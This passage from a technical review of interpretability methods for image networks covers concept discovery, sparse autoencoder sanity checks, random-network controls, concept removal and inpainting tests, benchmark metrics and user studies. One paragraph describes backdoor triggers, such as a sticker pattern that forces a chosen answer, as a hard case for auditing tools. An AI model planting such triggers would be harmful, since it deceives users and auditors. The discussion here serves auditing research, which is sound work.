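In the celebrity portraits, the flagged concepts correlated only weakly with gender, and their example images mostly showed the shape and length of hair. Removing these concepts still raised accuracy in the worst group from 43.4% to 53.8%. The method largely missed the planted shortcut as the dataset's labels define it, but the network may never have used gender as a single feature and may have relied on long hair instead. Vitry and colleagues suggest instead that gender is spread over the whole face and that small crops can't capture it as one direction. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

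*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) dealt with this problem more carefully in an experiment on sound recordings. It planted five misleading correlations and first checked which ones the classifiers had learned. They had learned four. The method described three of these clearly and the fourth, wind, only vaguely, as a continuous sound. Counting the fifth correlation as a miss would have been unfair, because the classifiers had not learned it.

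A hidden trigger, or backdoor, would be a harder test. An attacker trains the network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a small pattern, such as a particular sticker. Unlike ordinary shortcuts, this pattern doesn't appear in ordinary photographs. If none of the images used to fit a module contain it, neither NMF nor an SAE has any activations from which to learn its direction. A fair test would have to specify whether the auditor has any images with the trigger, and none of the shortcut experiments above addresses this.

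### Missed and extra features

A missed feature counts against a module only if the network uses the feature and the module had a chance to learn it. Even then, the failure may be due to a particular set-up. Gorton's first SAE covered only one branch, and another SAE might find a rare fish part if it were trained on more photographs of it. If the known features describe only the data, the module may have missed one because the network doesn't use it.

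Extra features are harder to judge because most lists of known features are incomplete. A concept that matches no label in ADE20K may be a texture that nobody labelled, and Gorton's additional curve detectors may be real. Showing that a module has invented a concept requires a complete list of what the activations contain. Researchers have such a list when they use synthetic activations, because they choose every feature themselves. In tests of this kind, the method of Doumanoglou and colleagues recovered all the planted directions, whereas SAEs have recovered few of the true features in other studies.

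A claim about importance is easier to refute than a claim that a concept exists. If a module ranked one of Yeh's ten irrelevant shapes highly, researchers could add that shape to many images and see whether the network's answers changed. If the answers stayed the same, the ranking would be wrong, even if the network represented the shape perfectly.

Another check is to run the module on networks trained without the shortcut, where any shortcut it flags is a false alarm. Vitry and colleagues trained such networks on digits with random colours. No concept scored above 0.7, but their threshold for flagging a concept was 0.55, so the method could still have raised some false alarms.

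## Random controls, interventions and human studies

For most networks people want to audit, nobody has a list of the features the network uses, so researchers cannot check a module's concepts against one. They can still test whether the module would find equally convincing concepts in an untrained network or with randomly drawn directions. They can also change a concept to see whether the prediction changes, and test whether people understand the network better with the concepts than without them.

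### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks have a similar problem. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights. If a method also produces a plausible explanation of that network, its plausible explanation of a trained network is weak evidence. The paper cites such results for heatmaps, probes and SAEs.

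The oldest results concern heatmaps. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) found that explanations from random networks looked much like those from trained ones. It suggests that simple features in the early layers dominate these explanations, and that the architecture largely determines those features even before training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews another set of checks from 2018, which only two of the heatmap methods fully passed. One check used a network trained on handwritten digits with random labels. The network identified digits no better than chance, yet many methods still produced sensible-looking heatmaps for a 0.

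The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to run the whole method on B randomised copies of the network and compare the scores:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095.

The paper's own tests use language models. In one, probes used BERT's layers to predict whether a film review was positive. They did much better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random ones at any layer. In another, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks. The input words already carry much of this information, and random layers preserve a lot of it.

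A module could find "striped" in an untrained network, because even random filters give different outputs for a striped shirt and a clear sky. "Striped" would describe the activations fairly, but the network wouldn't have learned it. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one therefore matters most for colours and textures. The trained network may still not use a concept that passes this control, so the concept needs a further test.

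### Random directions in place of learned ones

You can also randomise the module and leave the network unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this for SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after testing them on artificial activations whose true features were all known.

Each artificial activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of, on average, 20 of 3,200 random feature directions. The SAEs also had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data. The researchers tried four designs: TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, which learns a cut-off for each entry.

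When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The second version was more realistic, with the most common features appearing in about one in 16 inputs and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This would make it hard to find a watermark that appears on only a handful of photographs.

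This experiment is not specific to language, but its recovery problem may be harder than the one in some vision models. The dictionary had 32 entries for every activation, compared with at most four in M-CBM, and Korznikov and colleagues note that smaller ratios make recovery easier. The features were also independent, whereas image features such as wheels and roads often appear together. TopK again did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. With 20 entries active, the average similarity between a feature and its closest entry was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the other designs.

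For real activations there was no answer key, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions used to read the activations are random and never change, while the cut-offs and the decoder learn.

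They trained these on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. To measure interpretability, they had one language model describe an entry from the texts that activated it most, and another use the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the entry. Guessing would score 0.5, the best baseline scored 0.87, and the ordinary SAE scored 0.90.

The table shows three other measures for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best entry predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news story. The editing score measures whether changing the entries can change one fact in the model's answers but not another, for example moving Paris to Japan without changing the language Parisians speak.

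| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual measures aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. The second claim is better supported than the first. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline came close to the trained SAE on all of them. For each measure, they ran 30 statistical comparisons across layers, models and designs. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

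The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions among Gemma's 2,304 activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. More importantly, the encoder was trained freely, and the interpretability score depends only on when an entry is active. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7.

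So a high interpretability score may show that the encoder has learned to detect something coherent, but it gives little information about the dictionary direction. This matters for interventions that add or subtract that direction.

Some of the measures barely distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. On Llama, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance but still got an editing score of 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

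The evidence from vision is limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and completely random SAEs on four layers of a CLIP transformer, but only by looking at the images that activated a selection of rare entries. Some trained entries in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The 0.87 and 0.90 therefore shouldn't be quoted as results about image networks.

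The method itself would transfer easily. The researchers recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE and comparing them with the SAE on every measure used to support it. This requires little compute, since each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. In a similar test of bottleneck models, random words worked well as concepts when the classifier could use enough of them.

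### Removing a concept from the activations

A more direct test is to remove a concept and see whether the network's answer changes. If v is a concept direction of length 1, the simplest way is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

Take the cell over a beak, with activations a = (2, 0.5, 1) and the beak direction v = (0.8, 0, 0.6). Its beak score is 2.2, so removing the concept gives

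$$a' = (2,\ 0.5,\ 1) - 2.2 \times (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6) = (0.24,\ 0.5,\ -0.32)$$

The beak score is now zero, but the third activation is negative. If this layer ends in a ReLU, no photograph could produce that value, and the later layers never received one like it during training. The score for "hawk" might fall because the beak concept was removed or because the later layers were given an abnormal input.

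Setting the −0.32 to zero would fix this but bring back a beak score of about 0.19. Another option is to replace the concept's strength with its average, or with its strength in another photograph. This keeps each value realistic, though the combination may still be odd, such as a hawk's body with a duck's beak score.

To remove one SAE entry, it is better to subtract its contribution from the original activations than to reconstruct the activations from the remaining entries, because the reconstruction error would also affect the prediction.

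Every test that removes a concept needs a control, and removing a random direction can be a poor one. In a layer with 2,048 channels, a random direction typically accounts for about 2% of the length of the activations (1/√2,048). Removing it barely changes them, so nearly any direction that the module extracts will look important by comparison. A fairer control changes the activations as much as removing the concept does, for example by subtracting a random vector as long as the concept's contribution.

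Removal can also miss concepts that the network does use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal units copy the same input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Suppose both units detect huskies. Switching off either one changes nothing because the other is still on, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the network uses neither.

Adding the concept solves the problem here. In a photograph without a husky, both units are off, and switching on A alone makes the network answer "husky". Removing a concept tests whether the network needs it for a given image, while adding it tests whether it is enough to change the answer. Achtibat and colleagues' watermark, which helped the network but wasn't necessary, shows why both tests are useful.

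Adding a concept can also push its strength outside the normal range, particularly if researchers keep increasing it until the network's answer changes. A sensible limit is the highest strength found in real photographs. In large networks, the backup route may also be active only for some images, so researchers may not know which combinations of concepts to test.

### Removing an object from the picture

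Editing the photograph avoids impossible activations, since the network computes them in the usual way. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automate this for any classifier that returns scores, without access to its activations:

1. A multimodal language model lists the concepts it sees in the photograph, such as "beak" and "feathers".
2. A segmentation model outlines each one. Concepts it can't find are dropped from the list.
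3. An inpainting model erases one concept at a time and fills the gap with plausible background.
4. The classifier looks at the edited photograph, and the fall in its score for the original answer measures the concept's importance.

On about 15,000 photographs, removing a concept reduced a ResNet-50's confidence by 47% on average, and removing the most important concept in each photograph reduced it by 94%. The reductions for CE-FAM, which locates concepts from a network's activations, were 44% and 84%.

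Russo and colleagues also removed the three most influential concepts from photographs classified by CLIP, starting with the least influential of the three. One CLIP model's accuracy fell from 69% to 23% after the first removal, then to 11% and 7%. For "volleyball", the influential concepts included hair and, for two of the models, smiling faces.

Many of these drops may come from erasing the object itself. In an example explanation for the macaw class, "macaw", "parrot" and "plumage" caused large drops, while "beak" and "eye" caused small ones. A classifier should stop predicting "macaw" when the macaw is erased. The comparison with CE-FAM excludes regions that cover at least 99% of the photograph but doesn't otherwise control for region size. Erasing a region of the same size elsewhere would be a useful control.

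To check that the edits themselves weren't confusing the classifier, Russo and colleagues compared the edited and original collections using FID. The scores were low, at 0.76 and 1.20 on the two datasets, which suggests that the edited photographs look normal overall. But FID compares whole collections using features from one network, so it can miss a blurred patch that affects a different classifier on some of the images.

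OCCAM doesn't fix its list of concepts in advance, but the concepts still come from the multimodal model, so a large drop doesn't show whether the network has a direction for "beak". The editing step could still be used to test a concept module. If a discovered "beak" concept is real, erasing the region it marks should lower both its own score and the score for "hawk". This would work less well for textures, because you can't erase a zebra's stripes without repainting or removing the zebra.

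### Whether the measures agree

No single test settles the matter, so it would help if different measures favoured the same modules. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared five bottleneck models that need no human concept labels: CFM, DN-CBM, SALF-CBM, MSAE (a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP) and D-CBM, which clusters image segments. Their measures for these models don't need labelled concepts either:

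- **Semantic coherence** is the average similarity of the regions a concept marks in different photographs, according to DINOv2.
- **The visual polysemanticity score (VPS)** is the share of concepts whose 15 top images fall into clearly separate visual groups.
- **Concept polysemantic entropy (CPE)** also looks for mixed meanings, but it uses a vision-language model's descriptions of the regions.
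- **Dictionary disentanglement**, for SAEs only, measures how little the dictionary directions overlap.
- **Output completeness** tracks accuracy as concepts are set to zero or restored, in order of their effect on the correct class's score.

On everyday scenes from the MS COCO dataset, the first two gave these results:

| Model | Concepts with several visual meanings (VPS) | Semantic coherence |
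|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33.1% | 0.267 |
| D-CBM | 38.1% | 0.194 |
| MSAE | 39.5% | 0.349 |
| DN-CBM | 61.7% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65.2% | 0.160 |

The two rankings are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.7, but they cover only five models, and both measures depend on the same DINOv2 features. VPS counts a concept as mixed only if its images form distinct groups, so 15 unrelated images could pass as a single meaning. This might be why D-CBM does well on VPS while its coherence is close to DN-CBM's.

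CPE contradicts VPS, ranking CFM and MSAE among the models with the most mixed concepts. Alshami and colleagues favor VPS, which they introduced, partly because it fits the user studies that the models' developers published. Two of Alshami's colleagues, Jonas Fischer and Bernt Schiele, also worked on CFM, so independent evidence would be useful.

In a new study, 45 people judged 60 concepts. VPS had a correlation of 0.513 with these judgments (reported p = 0.023), compared with 0.175 for CPE (reported p = 0.002). These p-values can't both be right if the two correlations use the same concepts, because the weaker correlation should then have the larger p-value. VPS is probably closer to human judgment, but the study needs clarifying before anyone relies on it.

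Dictionary disentanglement is even less informative. It is 1 minus the average positive similarity between dictionary directions. All three SAEs scored highly, but a dictionary that had learned nothing would too. Random directions in a space of 768 activations, the size DN-CBM uses, would score about 0.986.

Different models do well on output completeness. Most models lost accuracy quickly when their most influential concepts were removed, which Alshami and colleagues count as a good result. CFM, the best model on VPS, lost accuracy more slowly on birds and on PartImageNet. Relying on a few concepts makes explanations shorter, but accuracy would fall just as steeply if a concept were a hidden code for the species.

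The benchmark reports correlations between measures only for supervised models, which learn from human concept labels. It calculates many of these correlations separately for two groups of three models, so each one is based on only three points and is very weak evidence.

The researchers also ranked six supervised models by how much of each concept's heatmap fell inside the correct region, using three heatmap methods. On birds, the rankings from Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient had a correlation of −0.03. On Pascal-Part, a dataset with small labelled parts, the correlation was −0.37. So the choice of heatmap method can change which model appears to locate concepts best.

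### Testing whether explanations help people

A concept list can pass every automatic test and still not help the person reading it. CRAFT measured usefulness by asking people to predict a network's answers. This is a harder test than the one in CFM's user study, which asked whether concepts look consistent.

The most realistic test so far was done with self-driving cars. Researchers at MIT and the company Motional developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which explains the decisions of the network that plans a car's movements, and published it in *Nature* in September 2026. Zewe (2026) reports that CW-Net shows concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist" without affecting how the car drives (*System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*).

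CW-Net ran in a real car on a private track with safety drivers, who take over if something goes wrong. Its explanations helped the drivers predict more accurately what the car would do. A larger simulation study with non-experts had similar results. Predicting the car's behavior is a good outcome to measure because a driver who expects a mistake has more time to react.

These studies are stronger evidence for concept explanations in general than for discovered concepts. CW-Net was given its concepts, in terms any driver understands. A discovered concept might have a vague name or none, and the driver would have to work out its meaning while the car was moving. CW-Net also explains a planner that uses several sensors, rather than an image classifier.

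Better predictions by drivers don't prove that the planner uses the concepts. A display that showed "cyclist ahead" might help a driver even if the planner had ignored the cyclist. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that CW-Net sometimes misclassifies concepts and that its developers describe it as a proof of concept for one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios. Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display.

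That problem gets worse as lists get longer. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations became much less useful to people beyond about 32 concepts, while the methods of the time used hundreds or thousands. By that standard, the full output of most SAE-based models is too long to be useful. Alshami and colleagues counted an average of 95 active concepts per bird photograph for CFM, 256 for MSAE and 615 for DN-CBM. Users need a short selection, so the importance measure used to choose it matters as much as the concepts.

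Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that explanations of the same network can change greatly with the probe dataset, the images used to connect the network to concepts. They studied supplied concepts, but discovered concepts also depend on the images. If the only gulls in the collection are at sea, a module may extract "water" as a reason for "gull", and if they are in car parks, it might extract "asphalt". Before trusting either reason, a user could fit the module again on different photographs and see which concepts reappear.
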